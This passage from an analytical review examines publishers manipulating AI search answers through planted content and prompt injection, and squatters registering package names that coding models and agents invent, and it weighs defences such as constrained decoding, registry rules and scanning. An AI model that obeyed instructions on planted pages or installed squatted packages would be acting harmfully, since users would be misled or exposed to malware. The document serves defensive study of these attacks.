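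A lottery can also help when publishers differ in skill. Suppose one publisher can write a page worth 1 on topic A or 0.95 on topic B, while its rival can write a page worth 0.9 on A but nothing useful on B. Under ranking by relevance, the stronger publisher writes about A, the rival never comes first, and users get a total of 1. If the engine instead flips a coin between pages of similar quality, the stronger publisher can expect only 0.5 from A, so it moves to B and users get 1.85. For two publishers, a rule that flips a coin whenever the weaker page is at least 68% as good as the stronger one has a price of anarchy of at most 1.683. Under ranking by relevance, the price of anarchy can come arbitrarily close to 2.

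These results assume that the engine knows which pages are relevant and that publishers gain only when users do. The second assumption excludes most manipulation, in which a publisher gains by misleading the user. The theory is therefore about honest publishers who drop useful material because it doesn't help their ranking. In *Competitive Search*, Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) acknowledge that users' and publishers' interests differ in practice. They also describe small ranking competitions between students in which the pages became less diverse, which gives some experimental support for the narrowing of content.

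### When rivals hold back

Hu models publishers whose gains come at each other's expense. In the model, published in 2025 and since revised, two publishers share a market worth 1 in every period. Each can attack by planting content that manipulates the AI search engine's answer. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a publisher whose attack alone succeeds takes the whole market. If both attacks succeed, the answer gets so bad that users leave, and the publishers share a market worth only β. On average, a publisher earns the following in each period:

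- 1/2 if both hold back
- 1/2 + p/2 − c if it attacks alone
- 1/2 − p/2 if only its rival attacks
- 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c if both attack

When attacks require few enough resources, the competition between two publishers is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. If the competition goes on indefinitely, the threat of retaliation can keep them from attacking. Hu's main case uses the harshest threat, known as grim trigger, in which both publishers hold back until one attacks, and then both attack forever.

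The first attacker gains p/2 − c once and then loses (1 − β)p²/2 + c in every later period. How much the later losses matter depends on the publishers' patience, the *discount factor* δ. A dollar earned next period is worth δ dollars today, so a loss that recurs in every later period counts δ/(1 − δ) times as much as a single loss today. Restraint can last if

p/2 − c ≤ δ/(1 − δ) · [(1 − β)p²/2 + c],

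which is the same as

δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²).

Take c = 0.02, β = 0.4 and δ = 0.65. If attacks succeed half the time, the first attacker gains 0.23 immediately and then loses 0.095 per period, which is worth about 0.18 today. Attacking pays. Other success rates give different results:

| Success rate p | Gain now | Loss in each later period | Lowest δ for restraint | Best choice at δ = 0.65 |
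|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.263 | 0.62 | Hold back |
| 70% | 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.66 | Attack |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.095 | 0.71 | Attack |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.047 | 0.73 | Attack |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.023 | 0.57 | Hold back |

A defence that lowers the success rate, p, from 90% to 50% therefore leads publishers who had held back to attack constantly. The gain from a surprise attack grows in proportion to p, but the damage to the market grows with p² because it requires both attacks to succeed. Lowering p from 90% to 50% cuts the gain by about half but the later losses by almost two thirds, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters the publishers.

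Limiting the success rate can also be futile if attackers choose how strong an attack to make. In this example the most profitable success rate is about 45%, so a defence that rules out anything above 50% doesn't change the attacker's choice. The limit would have to fall to about 13% before holding back became the better option. Even that may fail if weaker attacks cost less. If the cost is proportional to the success rate p and below 0.175 · p, some attack with a low success rate is always profitable.

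Raising the cost, c, works much more reliably. In the example, doubling c from 0.02 to 0.04 makes holding back the better choice at every success rate.

However, the paradox about lowering p depends on the threat of endless retaliation. Hu also analyses tit-for-tat, in which a publisher answers an attack with one attack of its own and then returns to restraint. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 2c/p, so lowering p at a fixed cost always makes restraint easier. But tit-for-tat requires far more patience. At a success rate of 50%, δ must be at least 0.92, compared with 0.71 under endless retaliation. Both conditions show only that restraint is possible, because publishers who expect each other to attack in every period have no reason to stop.

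It's hard to say which row of the table describes real search engines. Hu takes success rates from earlier experiments, where they ranged from at most 25% for instructions on someone else's page to nearly 100% in some direct tests. The estimated costs range from 0.015% to 45% of one period's profit, depending mostly on how valuable the search query is. If publishers differ, whether restraint lasts depends on the most tempted one. The owner of a throwaway website probably cares little about next year's profits.

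### Paying publishers for checkable facts

The engine in Hu's model never responds to the publishers, but the one in Xu and colleagues' repeated game adjusts its defence after each round of rewriting. It can compare each page before and after the rewrite, but must infer the publisher's strategy from these pairs.

In their simplified model, the engine's best penalty for manipulation, which weakens as manipulation and quality become more correlated, is

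α* = max(0, (B − kρ) / C),

where ρ is the correlation between quality and manipulation, and B measures how strongly a small penalty reduces the citations of the rewritten pages. The number k reflects the cost of penalising good pages by mistake, and C is a positive constant. Once ρ reaches B/k, the best penalty is zero and the competition can stall. Publishers have already made the improvements that pay, the engine barely penalises manipulation, and further rounds hardly help anyone.

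Xu and colleagues simulated five rounds of this competition with shopping queries. The simulated publisher rewrote its pages with AutoGEO, the method from the earlier visibility tests, and the engine added a warning about manipulation to its model's instructions. After the first few rounds, the rewritten pages were worse than the originals and the warning had lost most of its effect. The engine's answers were also less useful than they would have been without any rewriting. In a sample page, the edits started out mild but became a series of unsupported claims.

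Their proposed remedy is to reward good rewrites as well as penalising bad ones. They call it VCR, for verifiable-content rewards:

1. A language model compares the old and new versions of a page and counts the facts that the new version makes more prominent and the old version supports.
2. The engine gives the page a suspicion score, based on how much it changed and how closely it matches known manipulation strategies.
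3. The engine subtracts a credit for each supported fact, up to a limit.
4. The engine puts the least suspicious pages first in the model's input and adds a warning, but doesn't remove any page.

For example, a page about earphones earns credit for giving more prominence to the battery life, weight and sweat resistance its earlier version already mentioned, but not for adding "industry-leading".

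The results combine two percentages. The first is the share of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence takes away. The second is how far those pages end up above or below their visibility before any rewriting. For shopping queries and the main answering model, the results after five rounds were:

| Defence | Visibility taken away | Change from original visibility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
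| Warning | 2.7 | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2 | −50.8 | −0.6 |
| Deleting typical GEO phrases | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| VCR | 14.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 |

Xu and colleagues tested three sets of queries with three answering models. VCR had the highest sum in all nine combinations. Its lead over the best alternative averaged 12.1 percentage points and ranged from 2.2 to 24.1.

The sum is a questionable measure of a defence, though. If g₀ is the pages' original visibility, g₁ their visibility after rewriting without any defence, and g₂ their visibility with the defence, then

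(g₁ − g₂)/g₁ + (g₂ − g₀)/g₀ = g₂ · (1/g₀ − 1/g₁).

This sum is positive whenever rewriting would have raised visibility without a defence, no matter how well the defence works. The table implies that, without any defence, the pages rewritten under VCR would have gained about 19% in visibility, and those rewritten under the warning less than 1%. Part of VCR's lead therefore comes from publishers responding to it with pages that AI search engines are more likely to cite. That is good if the pages contain more useful facts, but the sum doesn't measure this.

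VCR also scores higher on direct ratings of quality, but by much smaller margins. A language model gave the rewritten shopping pages an average score of 0.760 under VCR and 0.741 under the best alternative. The answers scored 0.520 and 0.515 respectively, so users would hardly notice the difference.

Two further tests are more encouraging. When the publisher knew the reward rule and tried to exploit it, VCR's advantage shrank but stayed well above the result for the warning. The sum fell back to almost zero without the reward, which suggests the reward made the difference. It turned negative without the penalty, as publishers collected the credit and kept manipulating.

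VCR checks a page only against its own earlier version, so a false claim can earn credit if it was already there. Xu and colleagues chose this design because, when they let the verifier trust outside pages, the publisher created a page to support its made-up claims, and many of those claims went undetected. A new page has no earlier version, so it earns no credit. It also seems to escape the penalty, because the published algorithm gives a page with no recorded edits a suspicion score of zero. If so, VCR would do little against the planted articles that earlier experiments used.

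The theory behind VCR describes only small changes around a given starting point, and Xu and colleagues don't claim to have found an equilibrium for publishers who can rewrite their pages however they like. All the publishers in the experiments were language models competing on a single platform. One longer run stayed about the same from the fifth round to the eighth, so the results don't seem to depend on stopping after five rounds.

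### Why the rewriting may never stop

Publishers can also keep changing their pages even if the engine never changes its rule. Suppose two publishers compete for one citation worth 1, which goes to the page closest to what users want. Both pages start at the same point, at distance 1 from that target, and a publisher loses 0.8x² by moving its page x closer. If neither moves, they share the citation and earn 0.5 each. If one moves by 0.1, it gets the whole citation and loses 0.008. The other then moves by 0.2, and so on.

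If both publishers reach the target, each has given up 0.8 for half a citation, so one of them does better by going back to its original page. The other now has no competition and can move most of the way back too. Then the first can take the citation from it with a small change. There is no pair of pages that both publishers would keep.

*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models this competition as a game. It represents questions, pages and answers as points in space, where shorter distances mean greater relevance. The answer lies somewhere between the average of the k pages closest to the question and what the model would have written by itself. A page's share of the citations depends on its distance from the answer, but a publisher who changes a page to get closer can also move the answer. Publishers know everything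 about the game and take turns making any change that raises their own payoff, which is their share of the citations minus a penalty for departing from their original page.

Whether the pages settle depends on how the engine divides the citations:

- If the closest page gets everything, some games have no equilibrium.
- If closer pages get larger shares according to an exponential formula (softmax), an equilibrium isn't guaranteed. When small differences in distance have a large enough effect, publishers can go on making profitable changes forever.
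- If a page's share rises in a straight line as it gets closer than its rivals, the pages always settle, provided the answer draws on every page. If the engine uses only the closest few, the guarantee no longer holds.

The proof for the third rule uses a *potential function*, a number that rises by exactly as much as a publisher's payoff when that publisher changes its page. The number has an upper limit, so if publishers ignore gains below some small threshold, they eventually stop changing their pages.

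The guarantee doesn't cover the most important case, an AI search engine on the open web, because such an engine can't use every page. In simulations with five publishers, however, the pages usually settled even under some conditions the theory doesn't cover. Every run with the softmax rule settled when the answer drew on all five pages, and fewer did when it drew on only some of them. When the closest page got all the citations, hardly any run settled within 1,000 steps.

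Answers and citations were usually more relevant when the closest page got everything, even though publishers kept changing their pages and never reached a stable outcome. Publishers did worst under that rule because they had to move furthest from what they originally wanted to write. *The Search for Stability* (2023), an earlier study of ordinary search, had shown that putting the closest page first is best for users as long as the pages stay fixed.

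In these models, a page's position represents only what it is about, so a false page on exactly the right subject counts as perfectly relevant. The theory can therefore show whether publishers stop rewriting, but it is little help in judging whether users end up with accurate answers.

### Twenty rounds under one ranking

In the CHASE simulation described earlier, Gao and colleagues found that resembling the top pages became a weaker sign of quality. But it remained a positive sign in all six domains. Average quality hardly changed in several domains and rose for retail pages.

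The pages didn't become much more alike. Among retail pages, the average similarity between those competing for the same query fell slightly, from 0.731 to 0.720. But the top pages became easier to tell apart from the rest by measurable features such as length and formatting. A search engine's ranking could therefore appear to be improving when judged only by the features of successful pages, even as those features become less informative about quality.

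Unsupported claims also accumulated much less than in the shopping simulation with AutoGEO. Gao and colleagues had a language model check 3,472 rewrites, and it found made-up information in 3.4% of them. One likely reason is that CHASE tells its rewriting model to preserve the facts and invent nothing. Not all real publishers follow that rule, so CHASE may underestimate the damage from dishonest ones.

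CHASE ranks pages but doesn't simulate a complete search engine. As a check, Gao and colleagues had the ranking model write answers with citations. A cited page outranked an uncited one about 85% of the time, so the ranking is a reasonable stand-in for citations in this setting. They make no claim about where the process would end up if it ran past 20 rounds.

### Who moves first, and who can see what

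The five models make quite different assumptions about the competition:

| Model | Order of moves | What publishers know | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Basat and colleagues | Engine sets a lasting rule, then publishers choose topics | The rule and how often users ask about each topic | Less popular topics can disappear |
| Hu | Publishers move at the same time in each period | Whether the other has attacked | Restraint is possible if publishers are patient or attacks expensive |
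| Xu and colleagues | Publisher rewrites, then engine adjusts, in each round | The engine's last defence | Penalties alone lose their effect |
| Dekel and colleagues | Engine sets a lasting rule, then publishers take turns | Everything | Pages settle or keep changing, depending on the rule |
| Gao and colleagues | Engine keeps one ranking, and publishers adapt independently | Features of the top pages | Ranking becomes a weaker sign of quality |

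An engine that commits to a lasting rule can take publishers' likely response into account when choosing it, as in the lottery between pages. Xu and colleagues' engine responds last and reconsiders its penalty every round, so it weakens the penalty whenever too many good pages are hurt, even if a firm penalty might have discouraged manipulation. VCR may work partly because the engine commits to a reward rule for the whole competition and so regains some of the advantage of moving first. This is an interpretation, since Xu and colleagues didn't compare different orders of moves.

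The slower side effectively leads, so a search company may be the leader when it sets a ranking rule that takes months to test, and the follower when it adds a filter or warning within a day.

Publishers usually don't know the engine's rule. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) assumes that they do, and notes that without this assumption the games have incomplete information and require a different analysis. According to *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), such games can have an equilibrium in which publishers copy the pages that ranked highest before. Kurland and Tennenholtz report that participants in ranking competitions tended to copy earlier winners, and warn that false claims could spread this way if a page containing them ranks highly.

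Copying may be even more attractive in AI search because the answer shows everyone which pages the engine cited. CHASE comes closest to this situation, although it gives publishers clearer information about what works than they would have in practice.

Restraint between rivals depends most on what publishers can observe. Hu assumes that each publisher can see whether the other attacked, but acknowledges that real publishers see only rankings, citations and traffic. A publisher whose citations suddenly fall can't easily tell whether a rival has manipulated the answer or the search company has updated its model. It may retaliate against a rival that did nothing, or fail to respond to a real attack, and either mistake weakens the threat that keeps both sides from attacking.

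## Which defences take away the attacker's gain?

A squatter gains nothing from predicting a name that a model will output if strangers can't take control of that name, or if the user's tools refuse to install what a stranger has published under it, even if the model stays as predictable as before. The most reliable defences make the name impossible to register or give it to someone trustworthy. The most common advice, to check that a package exists, stops working as soon as a squatter registers the name.

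In the formula for expected harm, a defence in the model lowers p(n), the share of answers that contain the name n. A defence in the agent lowers q, the share of those answers that lead to an attempted installation. The registry controls s(n), whatever exists under the name.

### A model that can only write listed names

Adaptive unlearning makes invented names rarer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, go further and make them impossible in one setting. Valid package names form a finite list, so a program can check a name while the model is still writing it:

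1. Before anyone uses the model, the program turns the list into an automaton, a map of which characters can follow each beginning of a name.
2. As the model writes, a parser reads along and does nothing until a code block contains the command `pip install`.
3. Before each further token, the program works out which tokens would still lead to a listed name. Tokens often contain several characters, so it traces each one through the map character by character.
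4. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. The model chooses among the rest as usual.
5. The model can end the name only where a listed name is complete.

Suppose the list contains only `pandas`, `pandera` and `pillow`. After "pand", the model can write "as" or "era", but it can't write "le" or stop. The real list had 706,618 names from PyPI. Building the map takes 4.4 seconds, so the program builds it once and then loads a saved copy in under a tenth of a second.

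Liu and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds of automatically generated prompts on each of five small open models. They also tried giving the model real package names in the prompt, asking it to check its own answer, and both together:

| Model | Invented names, no defence | Best of the three alternatives | PackMonitor | Extra time with PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 5.77% | 0 | 13% |
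| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 1.30% | 0 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 1.95% | 0 | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 3.93% | 0 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 4.22% | 0 | 8% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model that can only write listed names can't write an unlisted one. The experiment mainly shows that the parser recognises install commands and that the delay is short, at most 0.6 seconds per answer. The models' scores on a standard coding test did not change, but that test asks for short functions, which rarely call for an install command. Retraining can lower coding scores sharply. When researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on answers without invented names, its rate of invented names fell from 16.14% to 2.66% on another set of questions, but its coding score fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

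The experiment did not measure whether the model named the package the user needed. A model that has written the first half of an invented name can't go back, so it has to finish with the name of a real package that begins the same way, and that package may have nothing to do with the task.

The method also covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not files that list a project's packages, and Liu and colleagues did not test it in agents. It needs the model's token scores, so providers and anyone running an open model can use it, but customers of a hosted model usually can't.

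### Who decides what enters the list

The guarantee doesn't keep out squatters if the list is a copy of the registry. A squatter can get onto the list by registering the name, and after the next update the model can write that name again. Liu and colleagues recommend regular updates so that the list includes new packages, but those updates would also add the squatter's package.

As with adaptive unlearning, an older copy of the package list excludes recent squatters but also recent legitimate packages. PyPI gained 130,000 projects in 2025, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, so a list that lags by six months would lack about 65,000 of them. PackMonitor's list is already out of date, since Churilov counted about 857,000 names on PyPI in July 2026, 150,000 more than the list contains.

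A company can instead approve packages one by one. A squatter would then have to get past a reviewer, and developers would have to wait for approval. Commercial Python distributions have long worked this way, but they offer hundreds of packages, compared with hundreds of thousands on PyPI.

### Why an existing package proves so little

An agent can look up each name in the registry before installing it, but names that a squatter has registered will pass this check. It catches only unregistered names, which would do no harm at that moment because the installation would fail. The check still helps find mistakes early, before they spread into documentation or skill files.

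Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four of the names that Raj and Sahu's tool had flagged and found a package on PyPI under each. One was `tabula`, which formats text tables and was last released in 2012. If a model recommends `tabula` for reading tables in PDF files, the correct package is `tabula-py`. Nothing suggests that `tabula` is an attack, but a user can't learn from the lookup that it is the wrong package.

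The check can also raise false alarms. Schipper found 34 different package names in a month of install commands from coding agents, a tiny sample. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was Schipper's own unpublished tool. A faulty first version of the script had also picked up the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries" as package names. The check would have missed these errors because all three names were registered.

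### Age, publisher, history and purpose

A better check examines the package itself, not just its name, and the simplest property to check is age. Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* (2026) reports that npm added a setting in February that makes the installer wait before it accepts a new release. A squatter can wait too. If a model stays in use for a year, a seven-day limit prevents about 2% of the possible installations. The main benefit is that scanners and researchers get seven days to find the malware.

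Age limits also fail in practice. *this week in package management* (2026) describes a developer who had set one. Their old version of pnpm, another installer for npm packages, silently ignored the limit and let in a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. The article also warns that attackers who control a version's timestamps can get around the waiting period in Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool.

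A tool can also check who published the package and how many releases it has had. Both take more effort to fake, though the PromptMink attackers kept up their packages for months. Finally, the tool can check whether the package belongs to the project the user had in mind. A package's owner can link its page to any repository, so the tool has to start at the project's own website and find which package is named there. Of these checks, only this one would reliably catch `tabula`, which is old and has a long-standing owner.

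*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) attaches a probability to each warning instead of a yes or no. A name missing from PyPI gets 98%. A package registered in the last 180 days gets 40% if it has a single release, 30% if its author field is empty, and 25% if its description has at most one word. If several of these conditions hold, the highest probability applies.

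The percentages for registered packages are the researchers' own guesses, but the method corrects them as reviewers check the warnings. The 30% starts out as if 3 of 10 earlier warnings had been right. After s more correct warnings and f more false ones, it becomes

(3 + s) / (10 + s + f).

If the next 20 warnings all turn out to be false, the figure drops to 3/30, or 10%.

Hillah and colleagues tested this on 1,734 Python programs from six models, 244 of which used a package that PyPI didn't have. The counts below follow from their published rates:

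| | Registry lookup only | With age, author and description |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 225 | 235 |
| Correct warnings | 215 | 215 |
| False alarms | 10 | 20 |
| Missed programs | 29 | 29 |
| Precision (share of warnings that are correct) | 95.6% | 91.5% |
| Recall (share of bad programs found) | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The test counted every package on PyPI as legitimate, so even a warning about a squatted package would have counted as a false alarm. This is why the extra data seem to have added only false alarms, and why the error rates don't measure how many squatted packages the method would catch. All ten additional warnings concern two young packages that nobody has shown to be malicious. The prompts asked for those names, so the models hadn't invented them. A tool that blocks only above 50% would have let both packages through.

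In everyday use, a much smaller share of the warnings would be correct. The models invented no packages in the 1,134 programs from ordinary tasks with well-known libraries. If one program in 1,000 contained an invented package and the error rates stayed the same, then among 100,000 programs the tool would flag 88 of the 100 bad ones and about 1,340 good ones. Developers tend to ignore a tool that raises so many false alarms, so a low-confidence warning should prompt a quick review rather than stop the work.

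Raj and Sahu found that flagging a package only if PyPI lists no maintainer and its page has no GitHub link worked as well as their classifier of 400 decision trees. A squatter can easily add a link, and Raj and Sahu did not test the rule against anyone trying to evade it. They also expect their classifier to flag legitimate new packages for months after publication.

### Searching before fetching

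For new GitHub projects, web search helped more than anything else Spira and colleagues observed. The benefit depends on the agent searching every time. Suppose an agent gets the address wrong in 90% of runs without a search and 2% of runs with one. If it searches in nine runs out of ten, it is still wrong in about 11% of runs, mostly those without a search. Developers can enforce the search by making the fetching tool reject any address the agent hasn't looked up first.

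The agent then depends on a search engine's ranking instead of the model's memory. A squatter has to get a page to rank for the project's title, which is hard for a popular project with many legitimate pages about it. It is much easier for an obscure project, as the data-void experiments showed. A planted page can also contain instructions for the model, even if the agent ends up at the right address. Search engines could make planting harder by rewarding checkable content, but this is still only a proposal.

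Checking the search result against a second source helps only if the attacker doesn't control both. A planted page and a squatted repository can confirm each other, so the second source should be something the attacker can't easily produce, such as a link from a well-known organisation's site.

### What registries refuse to register

PyPI's help page, quoted in the discussion *PEP 752*, says that PyPI may refuse a new name because it matches a module that comes with Python, looks too much like an existing project's name, or is on the administrators' list of prohibited names. That list includes `requirements.txt`, which people install by accident when they leave out part of a command.

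A squatter gains nothing from a prohibited name, however often models produce it. PyPI's naming rules already blocked most of the PyPI names that Churilov reported in April 2026, though 41 remained open. A stricter similarity rule could block more. Of the 104 names that all five models invent, 54 are one character away from a registered package, and those 54 make up 58% of the mentions. But 857,000 names are already taken, so a stricter rule would also block many new names chosen by honest publishers. Prohibiting specific names that models are known to invent would burden honest publishers much less.

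npm's owner prefixes also keep squatters out. One model in Churilov's study invented a package under the prefix of OpenTelemetry, a project for monitoring software, which already has 170 packages there. The installation fails, and no squatter can change that. PyPI has no such prefixes, although *PEP 752* proposes them, and 88 of the 104 shared names are PyPI names.

Prefixes protect users only if the model gives the correct owner, and models often get the owner wrong for new GitHub projects. If the wrong owner name is unregistered, a squatter can register it and control the prefix.

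### Limits on accounts and uploads

Registries can also make it harder to register many names at once. In June and July 2025, someone used more than 250 new accounts to publish 1,525 empty projects on PyPI. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) reports that administrators learned of this from a user whose model had recommended a nonexistent project. That was on 8 July, almost two weeks after the first uploads. They removed the projects and stopped accepting inbox.ru addresses, which also shut out the provider's honest users. During an earlier malware campaign, PyPI blocked all new users and projects for about ten hours, according to The Record's *Popular PyPI site for developers temporarily blocks functions due to malware campaign*.

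The 2025 campaign published about six projects per account. If an account costs an attacker 60 cents in effort, each name costs 10 cents. Limiting each account to one new project would raise the cost per name to 60 cents. In the earlier break-even calculation, squatting would stop being profitable at about 6,700 names instead of 40,000. That is an improvement, but the most frequent names would still be profitable, and honest developers who publish several packages would have to ask for exceptions.

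People can't realistically review every new project. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook puts new projects on PyPI at 8,000 to 24,000 a month, and the foundation behind it has one full-time engineer for PyPI's safety and security. Under a change announced in July 2026, npm uses software to scan each package before anyone can install it (GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, 2026). The scan delays publication slightly, and publishers can appeal if it blocks them. OpenSourceMalware's *npm prepublication malware scanning* objects that npm only moved an existing scan earlier, and that the same scanner had missed large campaigns. The earlier scan still helps, because the malware it detects no longer spends a few minutes or hours online.

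npm also changed its installer in 2026 so that it no longer runs a new package's install scripts by default. A squatter's code then has to wait until someone runs the program that uses the package, which agents often do right after installing it.

Much of the registries' other work in 2026 protects packages that already exist:

- PyPI no longer accepts new files for a release after 14 days, so a thief can't slip malware into an old version (PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026)).
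- npm can make a high-impact account read-only for 72 hours, to stop someone who has taken it over from publishing (GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026)).
- npm is ending the use of tokens that skip two-factor login for sensitive account changes (GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026)).

These priorities are sensible, given how much damage stolen accounts have done, but none of them hinders a squatter who registers an unused name from a new account.

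### Defenders can sample the same models

Defenders can also use predictable errors by asking a model the same questions as a squatter and acting on the answers first. Both sides pay the same price. In Churilov's study, about 40,000 answers cost $11 from DeepSeek V3.2 and $427 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Defenders have to repeat the queries for each new model, ideally before its release, when only the provider can query it.

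Defenders can't expect to find every name, but they can start with the most frequent. Blocking the 104 shared names would cover 42% of the mentions in Churilov's data, but the rest are spread over 2,178 names. Registries could do better by using their logs of failed requests.

Once defenders have a list of likely names, they can prohibit, register or watch them. Prohibiting a package name takes a registry almost no effort. Registering one is free, but whoever registers it then controls it. *Slopsquatting for the common good* is a forum thread about volunteers who claimed many likely names beginning with "mcp-", a common prefix for tools that connect to AI models. One participant replied that mass registration breaks PyPI's rules and that the volunteers should ask the administrators to prohibit the names. Another objected that honest projects would now need the volunteers' permission to use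 the names, and that an attacker could trick the volunteers into handing one over.

At $10 each, registering all 250,000 domains on Unit 42's list would cost $2.5 million a year, so the company watches for registrations instead. It gives priority to domains that a model produces even at low temperature and that both of its models produce. When someone registers a listed domain, the system checks the owner and the content, and drops the domain from the list if it looks harmless. In the published cases, this gave a few weeks' warning, but Unit 42 doesn't report how many attacks it missed or how many harmless registrations it had to check.

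Publishing such a list saves squatters from having to sample the models themselves, although Churilov's small test detected no effect from the accidental leak. Keeping the list secret gives limited protection, because anyone can produce a similar one by sampling the models. It seems best to give the names to the registry privately and publish only totals, as Churilov now does.

That works only if the registry accepts the list. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer took outside reports and that its support portal led to an unsuitable bug bounty programme, so the npm names went to Socket instead. In September, four months after the disclosure, Schipper looked up three names printed in an earlier version of the study and found that two were still free to register.

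### What each defence costs

| Defence | What the attacker must now do | What honest users lose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the model to listed names | Get onto the list, which is free if it copies the registry | Some speed, and packages missing from the list | No unlisted names from five small models; no test with squatted names |
| Check that the package exists | Register the name | Time spent on false alarms about private packages | Fails once the name is registered |
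| Check age, publisher and history | Wait, and maintain a believable package | Quick access to new packages and fixes | 88% recall for missing packages; unknown for squatted ones |
| Search before fetching | Get a planted page to rank | Time, and some exposure to planted text | Far fewer wrong addresses for new GitHub projects |
| Prohibit or reserve names | Find another name | A few usable names | Blocked most of the PyPI names reported in April 2026 |
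| Give owners a prefix | Take over the owner's account, or find a wrong owner that is free | Free choice of names under that prefix | Protects 4 of the 16 shared npm names |
| Limit new accounts | Create more accounts | Access for some newcomers | One large PyPI campaign, stopped after the uploads |
| Scan before release | Hide the malware from the scanner | A short delay and some wrongful blocks | Earlier scans missed large campaigns |
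| Watch likely names | Strike before the watchers react | Very little | A handful of cases, with no count of misses |

Some of these defences work much better together. Watching a name doesn't protect anyone who installs the package in its first hour, and a waiting period is of little use if nobody examines the package during it. If installers wait 14 days and watchers find 90% of squatted packages within that time, their users are exposed to only the remaining 10%. That wouldn't necessarily deter squatters, who spend so little on each name that one success in ten may still be profitable.
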